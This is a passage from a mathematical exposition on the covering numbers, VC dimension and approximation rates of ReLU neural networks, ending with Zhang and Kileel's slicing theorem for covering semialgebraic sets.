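The same inequality limits how well networks can approximate Lipschitz functions, here the functions on [0, 1] with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. The set of these functions has entropy of order 1/κ at radius κ, and networks with weights of at most 1 have entropy of order W²L² log W + W²L log(1/κ). If the networks approximate every Lipschitz function to within κ, their entropy must be at least of order 1/κ, so κ must be at least of order 1/(W²L² log W). A construction by Ou, Bölcskei and Philipp Schenkel achieves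 an error of this order.

A network with W²L weights reaches an error of order 1/(W²L²), ignoring the logarithm, so doubling the depth at fixed width doubles the number of weights and divides the error by four. The entropy formula explains why the error falls faster than the number of weights alone would suggest, since each weight can carry of order L log W bits of information about the target function. Matt, Riegler and Voigtlaender (2026), in *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory*, cite the construction as evidence that depth, and not the size of the weights, drives this unusually fast approximation. They also note that it requires discretising the weights "extremely finely".

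Matt and colleagues therefore limit the depth to a power of log n, where n is the number of nonzero weights, and the size of the weights to a power of n. The entropy of such a class at radius n^−α is then at most n times a power of log n. For functions of d variables with smoothness r (roughly, r bounded derivatives), these networks achieve an error of order n^−t for every t below r/d. For t above r/d, they fail to achieve it for almost every function under a suitable probability distribution. This distribution is as spread out over the class of functions as the entropy allows, so every small ball has very small probability.

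### Regression with networks

In nonparametric regression, the task is to estimate an unknown function g from m noisy measurements y_i = g(x_i) + σξ_i, where the ξ_i are independent standard Gaussian variables. The only assumption on g is some degree of smoothness. Suppose that we fit a network f̂ by least squares from a class F, some member of which lies within ε of g. Ou and Bölcskei, adapting an argument of Schmidt-Hieber, bound the expected squared error by a constant times

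ε² + (log 𝒩(ε², F) + 1)/m.

The constant depends on σ and on the largest values that g and the networks can take. The entropy appears as log 𝒩/m, whereas bounds on the generalisation gap contain √(log 𝒩/m). This is because, with squared loss, a function close to g has nearly the same losses as g, so the difference between their empirical risks fluctuates little.

For Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], they use networks of fixed width with weights of at most 1, and clip the outputs to the interval from −1 to 1. A network of depth L approximates g to within order 1/L², and the entropy of the class is of order L². Taking L of order m^(1/6) makes both terms of order m^(−2/3):

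E ‖f̂ − g‖² ≤ K(σ) m^(−2/3).

Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron showed in 1999 that, under mild conditions, the best possible squared error for a class from m samples is of order κ², where κ solves κ² = log M(κ)/m and M(κ) is the packing number of the class. For Lipschitz functions, log M(κ) is of order 1/κ, so κ³ is of order 1/m and no estimator has a better rate than m^(-2/3).

The best earlier bound for fully connected networks, by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer in 2021, had an extra factor of (log m)^6. At a million examples, m^(−2/3) is 0.0001 and (log m)^6 is about 7 million, so the extra factor matters. Kohler and Langer's networks needed arbitrarily large weights, which have no finite cover by rounding, and their proof used the VC dimension instead. Bounded weights made the covering argument possible for the new theorem. The new theorem still has large constants. For a million examples,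 its network is at least 61 units wide and more than 1,200 layers deep. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact least-squares solution.

For Lipschitz functions of d variables, the best rate is m^(−2/(d+2)), which is very slow when d is large. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, consider a class that avoids this problem. A function belongs to the spectral Barron class with index β > 0 if its Fourier transform is small enough at high frequencies that ∫ (1 + |ξ|)^β |f̂(ξ)| dξ is finite, where f̂ is now the Fourier transform of f and ξ a frequency. They prove that deep ReLU networks learn such functions with squared error of order

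m^(−(d+2β)/(2d+2β)),

up to logarithmic factors, and that no estimator can do better by more than such factors. For d = 100, β = 1 and a million examples, this expression is about 0.0009, while the corresponding one for Lipschitz functions is 0.76. The logarithmic factors matter here too. In the theorem for networks they come to about 10,000 at this sample size, even if the noise is bounded, so the guarantee takes effect only for much larger samples.

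Half of Ma and Yang's argument that their networks are nearly as small as possible relies on rounding. They cite an entropy bound for networks with s nonzero weights, s log(2LB^L(s+1)^L/ε), and compare it with a packing of the Barron class made of sums of cosines with whole-number frequencies up to some limit. The comparison shows that the approximation error is at least of order (sL log(sB))^(−1/2−β/d). Their own networks approximate each cosine with a narrow subnetwork, which reaches high frequencies by doubling the input in successive layers, so no single weight has to be large. The depth grows only like the square of log(1/ε), so the extra factor of L adds only logarithmic factors.

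### Unbounded weights

All these covers require a bound on the weights. Without one, the steep ramps described earlier have no finite cover in the maximum distance, even if the outputs are clipped. They do have one in an averaged distance. Two very steep ramps that start at t and t′ differ only between those points, so for inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1] their root-mean-square distance is about √|t − t′|. About 1/(2ε²) balls of radius ε then cover all of them.

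Ou and Bölcskei prove that this works for networks in general. If the outputs are clipped to [−1, 1] and the weights are unrestricted, the entropy in root-mean-square distance, under any distribution of the inputs, satisfies

log 𝒩(ε) ≤ C W²L² log(WL) log(1/ε).

Depth again appears squared, but log(1/ε) now multiplies the whole expression. For bounded weights, log(1/ε) multiplies only W²L, so at very small radii the bound for unbounded weights is larger by a factor of order L log(WL).

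Allowing unbounded weights improves the approximation of Lipschitz functions by at most logarithmic factors over weights of at most 1, because the root-mean-square error is still at least of order 1/(W²L² log²(WL)).

The proof of the entropy bound works by bounding the pseudo-dimension, which is the largest number of inputs at which the networks can lie above or below chosen thresholds in every possible combination. This number is finite for ReLU networks however large the weights are. The proof does not use rounding because a grid that covers all real weights is infinite.

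## Counting activation patterns and the VC dimension of ReLU networks

The activation pattern of a ReLU network on a fixed sample records which units are on for each input. Only finitely many patterns are possible, and as long as the pattern stays the same, the network's outputs on the sample are polynomials in the weights. A bound on the number of patterns therefore leads to a bound on the number of ways the network can label the sample, however large its weights are.

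### Shattering

A class of functions with outputs 0 and 1 shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the threshold functions on the line, which output 1 when x ≥ a and 0 otherwise, shatter any single point. They shatter no pair of points, because no threshold function outputs 1 on the smaller point and 0 on the larger, so their VC dimension is 1.

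The growth function Γ(m) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on m inputs. For thresholds it is m + 1, far below 2^m. The Sauer–Shelah lemma extends this to any class of VC dimension v, for which

Γ(m) ≤ (em/v)^v whenever m ≥ v.

Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, derives the Sauer–Shelah lemma from two facts. A class never produces more labellings of a set than the set has shattered subsets, and no shattered subset has more members than the VC dimension v. For the 0-or-1 error, Sutherland bounds the expected largest generalisation gap in the class by √(2 log Γ(m)/m), where m is the sample size and Γ(m) is the largest number of labellings the class produces on m points.

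The pseudo-dimension from the previous section is the counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. Each input is assigned a height, and a function labels the input 1 if its value there exceeds that height. The straight lines f(x) = ax + b have pseudo-dimension 2. To shatter three inputs, one line would have to lie above, below and above the three heights, and another below, above and below. The difference between the two lines would then change sign twice, which no straight line does. Richard Dudley proved in 1978 that any vector space of functions has a pseudo-dimension equal to its ordinary dimension, and *Learning Internal Representations* (2019) gives this theorem as the justification for the name.

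For curved families, the pseudo-dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. The three-parameter family of nested cosines described earlier has infinite pseudo-dimension because its members can approximate any list of values. The proof that ReLU networks have finite pseudo-dimension depends on a theorem about polynomials.

### Regions cut out by polynomials

The zero sets of polynomials cut space into regions. Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, bounded the number of regions, starting from a bound on the number of connected pieces in the zero set of one polynomial. The neural network argument needs only the number of sign patterns, that is, the different combinations of positive and non-positive values that the polynomials can take. For M polynomials of degree at most q in n variables, with n ≤ M, the number of sign patterns is at most

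2(2eMq/n)^n.

This is the form that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use.

Lines in the plane, where q = 1 and n = 2, provide a simple check of the theorem. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point, the M-th line crosses the earlier ones at M − 1 points, so it passes through M regions and splits each in two. M lines therefore make 1 + M(M+1)/2 regions, each with its own sign pattern. For 100 lines, the true number is 5,051 and the theorem's bound is about 148,000. The bound is about 29 times too large, but both grow like M².

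There can be more regions than sign patterns. The polynomial x² − 1 cuts the line into three regions but has only two sign patterns, since it is positive on both outer regions. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses only the number of patterns. If zero counts as a third sign, the bound becomes (8eMq/n)^n, which *Improved Generalization Bound and Learning of Sparsity Patterns for Data-Driven Low-Rank Approximation* (2022) takes from Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum. ReLU networks do not need this version, because a unit whose input is exactly zero outputs zero whether we call it on or off.

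### Cutting weight space layer by layer

We fix a sample of m inputs and treat the weights as the variables. Layer i has u_i units, and P_i is the number of weights in layers 1 to i, so P_L = P.

Before its ReLU, each first-layer unit computes w·x_j + b, which for a fixed input x_j is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. The signs of these m·u₁ polynomials in P₁ variables determine which units are on for which inputs. By Warren's theorem, the signs divide weight space into at most 2(2emu₁/P₁)^(P₁) cells. Within a cell, each first-layer output is either zero throughout or equal to its polynomial throughout.

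Now stay inside one cell. Each second-layer unit multiplies first-layer outputs by second-layer weights and adds a constant, so its input is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the weights of both layers. The signs of these m·u₂ polynomials cut the cell into at most 2(2emu₂·2/P₂)^(P₂) smaller cells. Repeating the step, the units of layer i receive polynomials of degree at most i in P_i variables. After the last hidden layer, the network's output on each input is a single polynomial of degree at most L in every cell. Applying Warren's theorem once more, to the signs of the outputs, gives

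Γ(m) ≤ ∏ 2(2em·i·u_i/P_i)^(P_i), with the product over i = 1, …, L,

provided that m is at least P₁ + … + P_L.

If the network shatters v inputs, then 2^v ≤ Γ(v). Taking logarithms in base 2,

v ≤ L + Σ P_i log₂(2ev·i·u_i/P_i).

Each P_i is at most P, so their sum is at most PL, and the logarithms are of order log P. The VC dimension is therefore O(PL log P). The same bound holds for the pseudo-dimension, since subtracting a fixed height from an output leaves a polynomial of the same degree.

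For the example network, the P_i add up to 545,501, and the explicit version of the theorem bounds the VC dimension by 10.6 million, or 117 times the number of parameters. At a million examples, the product bounds the number of labellings by 2^8,000,000, but only 2^1,000,000 exist, so the bound gives no information. Sutherland's bound on the expected gap falls below 1 at about 14 million examples, compared with about 630 million for the chaining bound computed earlier for this network.

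### Where the depth comes from

A weight in the first layer is a variable in the polynomials of every layer, so it counts L times in the argument, while a weight in the last layer counts once. Weights near the input therefore contribute more to the bound than weights near the output. Bartlett and colleagues call the average count over all weights the effective depth, which is close to 6 for the example network.

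Replacing each ReLU with a threshold unit, which outputs only 0 or 1, removes the dependence on depth and gives a VC dimension of order P log P. Inside a cell, the outputs of each layer are constants, so the inputs to the next layer's units are linear in those units' own weights. The counting argument therefore includes each weight only once.

Activations made of curved polynomial pieces have the opposite effect. With pieces of degree 2, the polynomial degree can double at each layer, so the logarithm of the degree can grow in proportion to depth. Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir proved the resulting upper bound, O(PL² + PL log P), in 1998. It is still unknown whether the L² is necessary. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), which treats powers of the ReLU, uses textbook bounds of order P² and L²P log P.

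### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the bound for ReLU networks is nearly optimal. There is a constant C such that, for any P and L with P > CL > C², some ReLU network with at most P parameters and L layers has VC dimension at least PL log₂(P/L)/C. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor whenever L is smaller than P^0.99, which is true of practically every network in use.

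The lower bound comes from bit extraction, a way of storing many labels in one weight. Take a table of zeros and ones with n rows and b columns. Each of the nb inputs is a pair (j, i) of a row and a column, encoded as two one-hot vectors, and the network must output the entry in row j and column i. It stores row j as a single weight a_j between 0 and 1, whose binary digits are the entries of the row. The first layer multiplies the one-hot vector for j by the vector of weights, which selects a_j, and the remaining layers extract its digits and return the i-th. The n weights can be chosen to store any such table, so the network shatters the set of nb inputs.

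The leading binary digit is 1 when the number is at least ½, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1, but it can rise from 0 to 1 over an interval that contains no b-digit number. Doubling the number and subtracting the digit brings the next digit to the front. Each digit takes a constant number of layers, so L layers can read about L digits from each of about P weights. This gives a VC dimension of order PL, which Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir proved earlier.

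The 2019 proof gets the logarithmic factor by reading r binary digits of a number at once. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and uses a small subnetwork to detect each part. The part that contains the number determines its first r digits. Each block of r digits takes five layers and about (11 + r)2^r parameters. With r equal to half of log₂(P/L), the detectors use only a small share of the parameters, and the network reads about L log(P/L) digits per weight.

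With 91,001 parameters, eight layers and r = 9, the construction gives a network that can store 80,703 nine-digit weights and shatter 726,327 inputs, about eight per parameter. This network has as many parameters as the example network but a very different layout, with more than 80,000 input coordinates. Its VC dimension is at least one fifteenth of the upper bound for the example network.

Reading more digits per layer cannot improve the lower bound. If a network computes the last binary digit of every whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1, its output must cross the value ½ at least 2^b − 1 times. A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function with at most about (24P/L)^L pieces, and each piece crosses ½ at most once, so the number of digits b is at most of order L log(P/L).

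A large VC dimension guarantees only that a network can realise every labelling of some set of inputs. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, study a stronger requirement, that networks of a given size can fit every set of m labelled points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart. For a fixed input dimension and c possible labels, they construct such networks with width W and depth L, where W²L² log W is of order m(log(1/δ) + log c). The construction projects the points onto a line and packs blocks of positions and labels into long integers. Later layers extract the digits and find the matching position. When δ is as small as e^(−m), the number of parameters must be of order m, so depth no longer lets a network store more labels than it has weights.

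### From pseudo-dimension to covering number

A bound on the pseudo-dimension gives a cover through a short argument. Let a class of functions have values between 0 and B and pseudo-dimension v, and mark the heights ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on below B. For each function, record whether it exceeds each height at each of the m sample inputs. The record consists of at most mB/ε yes-or-no answers. By the definition of pseudo-dimension, no more than v of these questions can receive every combination of answers, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of different records. Two functions with the same record lie within ε of each other at every input in the sample. Keeping one function for each record therefore gives an ε-net with at most

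(emB/(εv))^v members, for m ≥ v.

This is a theorem in Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett's 1999 textbook on neural network learning. Statisticians use it, or similar results, to derive error rates for networks without restricting the weights. *Deep Neural Newsvendor* (2023) applies it to networks that decide how much stock to order, and *Universal Consistency of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) combines a similar result with Bartlett and colleagues' bound. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) extends the argument to networks in which most weights are zero.

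The factor m inside the bracket adds a logarithm of the sample size to the entropy. David Haussler removed it in *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube* (1991). In a class of VC dimension v, any set of labellings that pairwise differ on at least a fraction τ of the inputs has at most (c/τ)^v members, for some constant c, regardless of the number of inputs. Applying this bound to the records of heights gives a cover of size (cB/ε)^v when distance is the average of |f − g| over the sample. In root-mean-square distance, the exponent is at most 2v. Dudley's integral then bounds the gap by a constant times √(v/m), without a logarithm of m.

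In all these bounds the exponent of 1/ε is the pseudo-dimension or a small multiple of it. For the example network with outputs clipped to [0, 1] and a sample of 14 million inputs, the first formula bounds the entropy by about 62 million at ε = 0.01. The bound from rounding was 4.9 million at the same accuracy, but it holds only for weights of at most 1.

The exponent can be much larger than the number of parameters, even though F(X) never has dimension above P. Some of this excess is unavoidable. If a network shatters v inputs with outputs of exactly 0 and 1, its evaluation set on those inputs contains all 2^v lists of zeros and ones. One can choose more than 2^(0.18v) of these lists so that any two differ in at least a quarter of their entries, so the entropy at any root-mean-square radius below ¼ is at least of order v. Since v can be of order PL log(P/L), no bound of the form P log(c/ε),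 with c independent of depth, holds for every sample.

At small radii ε, however, the pseudo-dimension bound overstates how fast the entropy grows. On a fixed sample, F(X) is a finite union of polynomial images of cells in P-dimensional space, so its entropy dimension is at most P. An entropy of P(L log W + log(1/ε)) would be large enough to account for the shattered sets and would still grow at the right rate as ε shrinks. The pseudo-dimension bound multiplies log(1/ε) by PL log P instead of P.

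### Rational activations and the degree of algebraic sets

VC bounds of this kind usually come from counting connected pieces. *An Improved Bound on the VC-Dimension of Neural Networks* does this for polynomial activations, and any better bound on the number of pieces directly improves the VC bound. Pardo and Sebastián (2025), in *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*, use degrees instead. The degree of an algebraic set is the number of points where a typical plane of complementary dimension meets it, so a line has degree 1 and a parabola has degree 2.

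They work over algebraically closed fields, number systems such as the complex numbers in which every non-constant polynomial has a root. Their classifiers come from polynomial equations and from conditions that a polynomial is not zero. Let Ω be the set of allowed parameters, and let V be the set of pairs of a parameter and an input that receive the label 1. The *Erzeugungsgrad*, or generation degree, of V is the smallest total degree of a collection of algebraic sets from which unions, intersections and complements can produce V. Writing g for this number, they prove

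Γ(m) ≤ deg(Ω) · (1 + mg)^(dim Ω).

The proof resembles the cell count. Each input x_j splits Ω into the parameters that give x_j the label 1 and those that do not. Fixing x_j does not increase the degrees of the sets involved, so the m splits together have generation degree at most mg. This bounds the number of cells they cut Ω into, and each cell corresponds to one labelling.

The VC dimension is therefore at most the dimension of Ω, up to logarithmic factors and an additive term log₂ deg(Ω). For the classifiers that output 1 off a line in the plane, the dimension of Ω and the VC dimension are both 3, and the theorem's upper bound is 18. The exponent is the dimension of the parameter set even when the parameters satisfy equations. For instance, orthogonal 100 × 100 matrices have 10,000 entries but form a set of dimension 4,950. The 5,050 quadratic equations that define this set add at most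 5,050 to log₂ deg(Ω).

If a network's activation is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most q, its output can be written as one polynomial divided by another. This gives a bound on log Γ(m) of order Q(L log(qs) + log m), where s bounds the memory needed to evaluate the network and Q, the number of units times s, is at least the number of weights. Depth again multiplies the parameter count, because the degree of the output can grow exponentially with depth.

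The theorem of Pardo and Sebastián is more general than the older arguments because it holds in every characteristic. The older arguments also apply to classifiers over the complex numbers, by treating each complex number as two real ones. They fail over fields of positive characteristic, such as the algebraic closure of a finite field, because these have no connected pieces of the usual kind to count. The theorem's classifiers test whether an output is zero, whereas ordinary networks classify by the sign of a real number. The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks at all, because max(x, 0) needs an ordering of the numbers and no algebraically closed field has one compatible with its arithmetic.

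## Covering sets defined by polynomials

An entropy bound has to use the geometry of the evaluation set F(X) to reduce the coefficient of log(1/ε) from PL log P to P. Zhang and Kileel prove a covering bound for sets described by polynomials, such as the pieces of F(X). Their proof uses little more than a grid and induction on dimension.

### Varieties, images and semialgebraic sets

A real algebraic variety is the set of real solutions to a system of polynomial equations. For example, x² + y² = 1 gives a circle, and xy = 0 gives two crossing lines. A variety can also have parts of different dimensions. The Whitney umbrella, given by x² = zy², consists of a surface that crosses itself along the upper half of the z-axis, together with the lower half of the axis, which is one-dimensional. The 100 × 100 matrices of rank at most 5 form a variety in a 10,000-dimensional space, because a matrix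 has rank at most 5 exactly when all its 6 × 6 subdeterminants are zero.

A polynomial image is the set of all values of a polynomial map. For example, the image of s ↦ (s, s²) is a parabola. The 100 × 100 matrices of rank at most 5 are also a polynomial image, since they are the products ABᵀ of two 100 × 5 matrices, and the entries of ABᵀ are polynomials of degree 2 in the 1,000 entries of A and B. Some polynomial images are not varieties. The image of s ↦ s² is the half-line of non-negative numbers, but any polynomial that vanishes on the half-line vanishes on the whole line.

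A semialgebraic set is one described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, or a finite union of such sets. Discs and half-lines are semialgebraic, and so is the graph of the ReLU, which is the union of the half-lines {y = 0, x ≤ 0} and {y = x, x ≥ 0}. Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg proved that the image of every polynomial map is semialgebraic.

### Regular sets

A plane of codimension j in D-dimensional space is the solution set of j independent linear equations, so it has dimension D − j. Codimension 0 means the whole space, and codimension 1 means a hyperplane. A set V is (K, k) regular if

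- almost every plane of codimension at most k meets V in at most K connected pieces, and
- almost every plane of codimension greater than k misses V.

"Almost every" means that a randomly chosen plane violates the condition with probability zero. The unit circle is (2, 1) regular because lines meet it in at most two points and a random point of the plane almost surely misses it. A sphere in three dimensions is (2, 2) regular, a set of K points is (K, 0) regular, and a convex set of dimension k is (1, k) regular because all its slices are convex.

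The number K measures how much a set winds. A sine curve with n full waves crosses the horizontal axis about 2n times, so K must be at least about 2n, and a sine curve that never ends is not regular for any K. The evaluation set of the three-parameter family of nested cosines, whose surfaces pass through a typical region of space infinitely often, is not regular for any K either.

Bounding the number of times lines cross a curve also bounds its length. The Cauchy–Crofton formula gives the length of a plane curve in terms of the average number of times lines cross it. If a curve lies in the unit disc and almost every line crosses it at most K times, its length is at most πK. The unit circle attains this bound with K = 2. *Equidistribution of currents under Anosov group actions* (2026) applies the same idea in higher dimensions. It defines the degree of a k-dimensional real algebraic set as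 the largest number of pieces in a slice of codimension k, and bounds the set's k-dimensional volume in terms of this degree.

### The slicing theorem

Zhang and Kileel's main theorem concerns a (K, k) regular set V in D dimensions that lies in a cube of half-side t. For every ε up to the diameter of V,

log 𝒩(V, ε) ≤ k log(2tkD^(3/2)/ε) + log 2K.

The proof is easiest to see for a curve in the plane. Let V be a (K, 1) regular curve in the square [−t, t]². We divide the square into a grid of cells of diameter at most ε, choosing the grid lines so that each crosses V at most K times. The lines cut V into pieces, each inside one cell.

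Some pieces may not touch the grid at all. Each of these is a whole connected component of V, so there are at most K of them, and a ball of radius ε centred anywhere in the piece covers it. Every other piece touches a grid line at some point of V. A ball of radius ε centred at that point covers the piece, because no two points of a cell are more than ε apart. One ball for each untouched piece and one for each crossing therefore cover the curve:

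𝒩(V, ε) ≤ K + K · (number of grid lines).

The cells have side ε/√2, so the grid needs about 2√2·t/ε lines in each direction, and the bound is of order Kt/ε.

For a surface in three dimensions, the grid consists of planes, and each plane cuts the surface in a curve instead of a few points. The argument for curves covers each curve with balls of some radius r centred on it. Let s be the diameter of a cell. If a piece of the surface touches a wall of its cell at a point u, then u lies on one of the curves, so some centre v is within r of u. The whole piece lies within s of u, and so within r + s of v. Enlarging every ball from radius r to r + s therefore covers all such pieces, and the pieces that touch no wall need at most K more balls.

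The general proof repeats this step k times. It starts with slices of codimension k, which consist of at most K points each and need balls of radius 0. Each step adds one dimension to the slices and s to the radius, so the final radius is ks, and we choose s = ε/k. A cell of diameter s in D dimensions has side s/√D. The grid therefore needs at most 2t√D/s hyperplanes in each of D directions, and in total at most

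2tD^(3/2)/s = 2tkD^(3/2)/ε.

Each step multiplies the number of balls by at most this amount, so there are at most K(2tkD^(3/2)/ε)^k balls after k steps. Doubling this bound accounts for the pieces that miss the grid.

The induction requires slices of a regular set to be regular themselves. Zhang and Kileel show that almost every slice of codimension j is (K, k − j) regular. The grid must avoid the exceptional planes, such as a coordinate hyperplane that contains a flat part of V. These planes have measure zero, so an arbitrarily small shift or tilt of each grid plane avoids them.

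The theorem does not depend on the volume or curvature of V. Many covering results for smooth surfaces require a lower bound on the reach, the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has a unique nearest point in it. Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the variety hypothesis*, point out that smooth algebraic sets of a fixed degree can have arbitrarily small reach. For example, the hyperbola xy = c has reach at most √(2c), which goes to zero as c does. However small c is, a line meets the hyperbola at most twice, so the slicing bound does not change.

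### The unit circle at ε = 0.1

The smallest cover of the unit circle by balls of radius 0.1 has 32 balls. With D = 2, k = 1 and t = 1, the theorem bounds the covering number by 2K · 56.6, which is about 226 for K = 2.

Carrying out the construction by hand gives a number between the two. A grid with 28 vertical and 28 horizontal lines has cells of diameter just under 0.1. Each line crosses the circle twice, and every piece of the circle touches the grid, so 112 balls cover it. The theorem's bound is about twice as large because it includes a factor of 2 that accounts for pieces that don't touch the grid, and the circle has none. The remaining factor of 3.5 between 112 and 32 arises because the grid cuts the circle into pieces with an average length of 0.056, and the proof uses a separate ball for each.

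If we know only that the circle is the solution set of a quadratic equation in two variables, we have to take K from a general lemma about varieties, which gives K = 16. The bound on the covering number then rises to about 1,810. Bounds on test error use the logarithm of the covering number, and the natural logarithms of 32, 226 and 1,810 are about 3.5, 5.4 and 7.5.

### How degree limits the number of pieces

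The general values of K come from a theorem that Ivan Petrovskii and Olga Oleinik proved around 1950, and John Milnor and René Thom proved independently in the 1960s. If polynomials of degree at most d in D variables define a variety, the variety has at most

d(2d − 1)^(D−1)

connected pieces, however many equations there are. Warren's count of regions in weight space starts from a bound of the same type.

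Milnor's argument explains the formula. Adding up the squares of the polynomials turns the system into a single equation of degree 2d. A small perturbation then surrounds each piece of the solution set with a smooth closed surface. The first coordinate has a maximum and a minimum on each surface, and at these points the partial derivatives of the surface's polynomial in the other D − 1 directions are zero. The points therefore satisfy one equation of degree 2d and D − 1 equations of degree 2d − 1. By Bézout's theorem, these equations have at most 2d(2d − 1)^(D−1) isolated solutions, and each surface contains at least two of them.

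The covering number can grow exponentially in D, even for a set of dimension 0. For example, the D equations (x_i − 1)(x_i − 2)⋯(x_i − d) = 0, one for each coordinate, have d^D isolated solutions, because each coordinate can be any of the numbers 1 to d. Covering these points at a small radius takes d^D balls, so the entropy is D log d.

Zhang and Kileel use the theorem to find K for several kinds of sets. Slicing a variety only adds linear equations, so the same bound applies to every slice. A variety of dimension k is therefore ((2d)^D, k) regular.

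The count is much smaller for images of polynomial maps. Let p be a map from k variables to D coordinates, each a polynomial of degree at most d, and let L be a plane of codimension j. The inputs x for which p(x) lies in L are the solutions of j polynomial equations of degree at most d in only k variables, so they form at most (2d)^k connected pieces. A continuous map sends each connected piece to a connected set, so the slice of the image by L also has at most (2d)^k pieces. The image is therefore ((2d)^k, k) regular, and K does not depend on the ambient dimension D.

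For the 100 × 100 matrices of rank at most 5, the bound on K depends heavily on whether we treat the set as a variety or as the image of a polynomial map. As a variety, it has D = 10,000 and d = 6, so log K is at most 10,000 · log 12, or about 24,800. As an image, it has 1,000 variables and d = 2, so log K is at most 1,000 · log 4, or about 1,390. The set has dimension 975. For the part inside the unit ball, the slicing theorem bounds the entropy at ε = 0.01 by about 50,000 with the variety's K and about 27,000 with the image's.

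Intersecting an image with a ball of radius c changes K slightly, because the proof describes the ball using an extra variable w and the equation ‖p(x)‖² + w² = c². This gives K = (4d)^(k+1), which still does not depend on D.

The same method works for semialgebraic sets. The inequality q ≤ 0 holds exactly when q + w² = 0 for some real number w, so b inequalities add b variables and K is at most (2d)^(D+b). Zhang and Kileel also give bounds that are smaller for some values of b, replacing (2d)^b with 7^b·D or (Cb²)^D for some constant C. A finite union of regular sets is regular, and its K is at most the sum of their K values.

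For rational maps, whose coordinates are ratios of polynomials of degree at most d, the proof multiplies all D denominators together. This raises the degree to at most Dd + 1 and gives K = (2Dd + 1)^(k+1). Since log K grows only logarithmically in D, the lemma is usable for networks with rational activations. The bound can be loose in small cases. The rational map s ↦ ((1 − s²)/(1 + s²), 2s/(1 + s²)) covers the unit circle except for one point, and the lemma gives K = 81, partly because the proof includes the shared denominator twice in the product.

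### Earlier bounds and the volume of tubes

Anatoli Vitushkin introduced the idea of measuring a set by its slices in the 1950s. His variations of a set are the average numbers of connected pieces in its slices, with one average for each codimension. Leonid Ivanov developed the theory in a 1975 book, and Yosef Yomdin and Georges Comte used it in 2004 to bound the covering numbers of semialgebraic sets. Their bound has the right multiple of log(1/ε) but contains a constant that depends on D. According to Zhang and Kileel, the logarithm of that constant is at least of order D log D.

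Another way to bound the covering number of V uses the volume of a tube around it. The ε-tube around V is the set of all points within ε of V. The balls of radius ε/2 around the points of a largest ε-packing of V do not overlap, and they all lie in the ε/2-tube. The covering number is therefore at most the volume of the ε/2-tube divided by the volume of one ball. For the unit circle at ε = 0.1, the ε/2-tube has area 0.2π and each ball has area 0.0025π, so the bound is 80.

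Martin Lotz bounded the volume of tubes around smooth complete intersections in 2015. A complete intersection is a variety defined by as many equations as its codimension. Saugata Basu and Antonio Lerario extended the result to all real varieties in 2022. The table compares what each result adds to the leading term k log(1/ε), for sets in the unit ball and k much smaller than D.

| Source | Sets | Terms added to k log(1/ε) |
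|---|---|---|
| Yomdin and Comte | semialgebraic sets with B equations and inequalities | O(D log d + D log B + D log D) |
| Yomdin and Comte | varieties | O(D log d + D log D) |
| Lotz | smooth complete intersections | O(D log d + k log D) |
| Basu and Lerario | varieties | O(D log d + k log D) |
| Zhang and Kileel | semialgebraic sets with b inequalities | O(D log d + b + k log D) |
| Zhang and Kileel | varieties | O(D log d + k log D) |
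| Zhang and Kileel | polynomial images | O(k log d + k log D) |

For varieties, the slicing theorem matches the best earlier result with a much shorter proof. The improvement is in the last row. With D = 1,000,000 coordinates and k = 91,001 variables (the parameter count of the example network), D log D is about 13.8 million and k log D is about 1.3 million. The tube results apply to an image only if we first find equations for a variety that contains it. These equations can have exponentially higher degree than the map, and finding them for low-rank tensors (the many-way counterpart of low-rank matrices) is an active area of research.

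Covers also bound the volume of tubes. If balls of radius ε around the points of a net cover V, balls of radius 2ε around the same points cover the ε-tube around V, so the tube's volume is at most 𝒩(V, ε) times the volume of a ball of radius 2ε. Zhang and Kileel apply this to the angle between a random tensor and the nearest tensor of low rank. If the unspecified constants in their theorem equal 3, a 100 × 100 × 100 tensor with independent Gaussian entries lies within an angle of π/7, about 26 degrees, of some tensor of rank at most 30 with probability below e^(−139,455). Good low-rank approximations therefore exist only for data with special structure.

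Geometers use similar volume bounds for quite different problems. In *Establishing the Polynomial Wolff Axioms for δ-Separated δ-Tubes With #o-minimality*, Binyamini and Salant (2026) study how much volume a semialgebraic set must have if it contains large parts of many thin tubes pointing in different directions. They recount how Nets Katz and Keith Rogers used a lemma of Richard Wongkew to bound the volume of the δ-neighborhood of a variety, inside a ball of constant radius, by δ^(D−k) times a polynomial in the degree. *Curved Kakeya problems and the projective geometry of paths* (2026) takes a volume estimate from Yomdin and Comte's book, with a constant that depends on the number and degrees of the polynomials. How the constants grow with D doesn't matter when D is fixed, as it usually is in such problems, but it matters for an evaluation set because D grows with the number of training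 examples.

### Dependence on the ambient dimension

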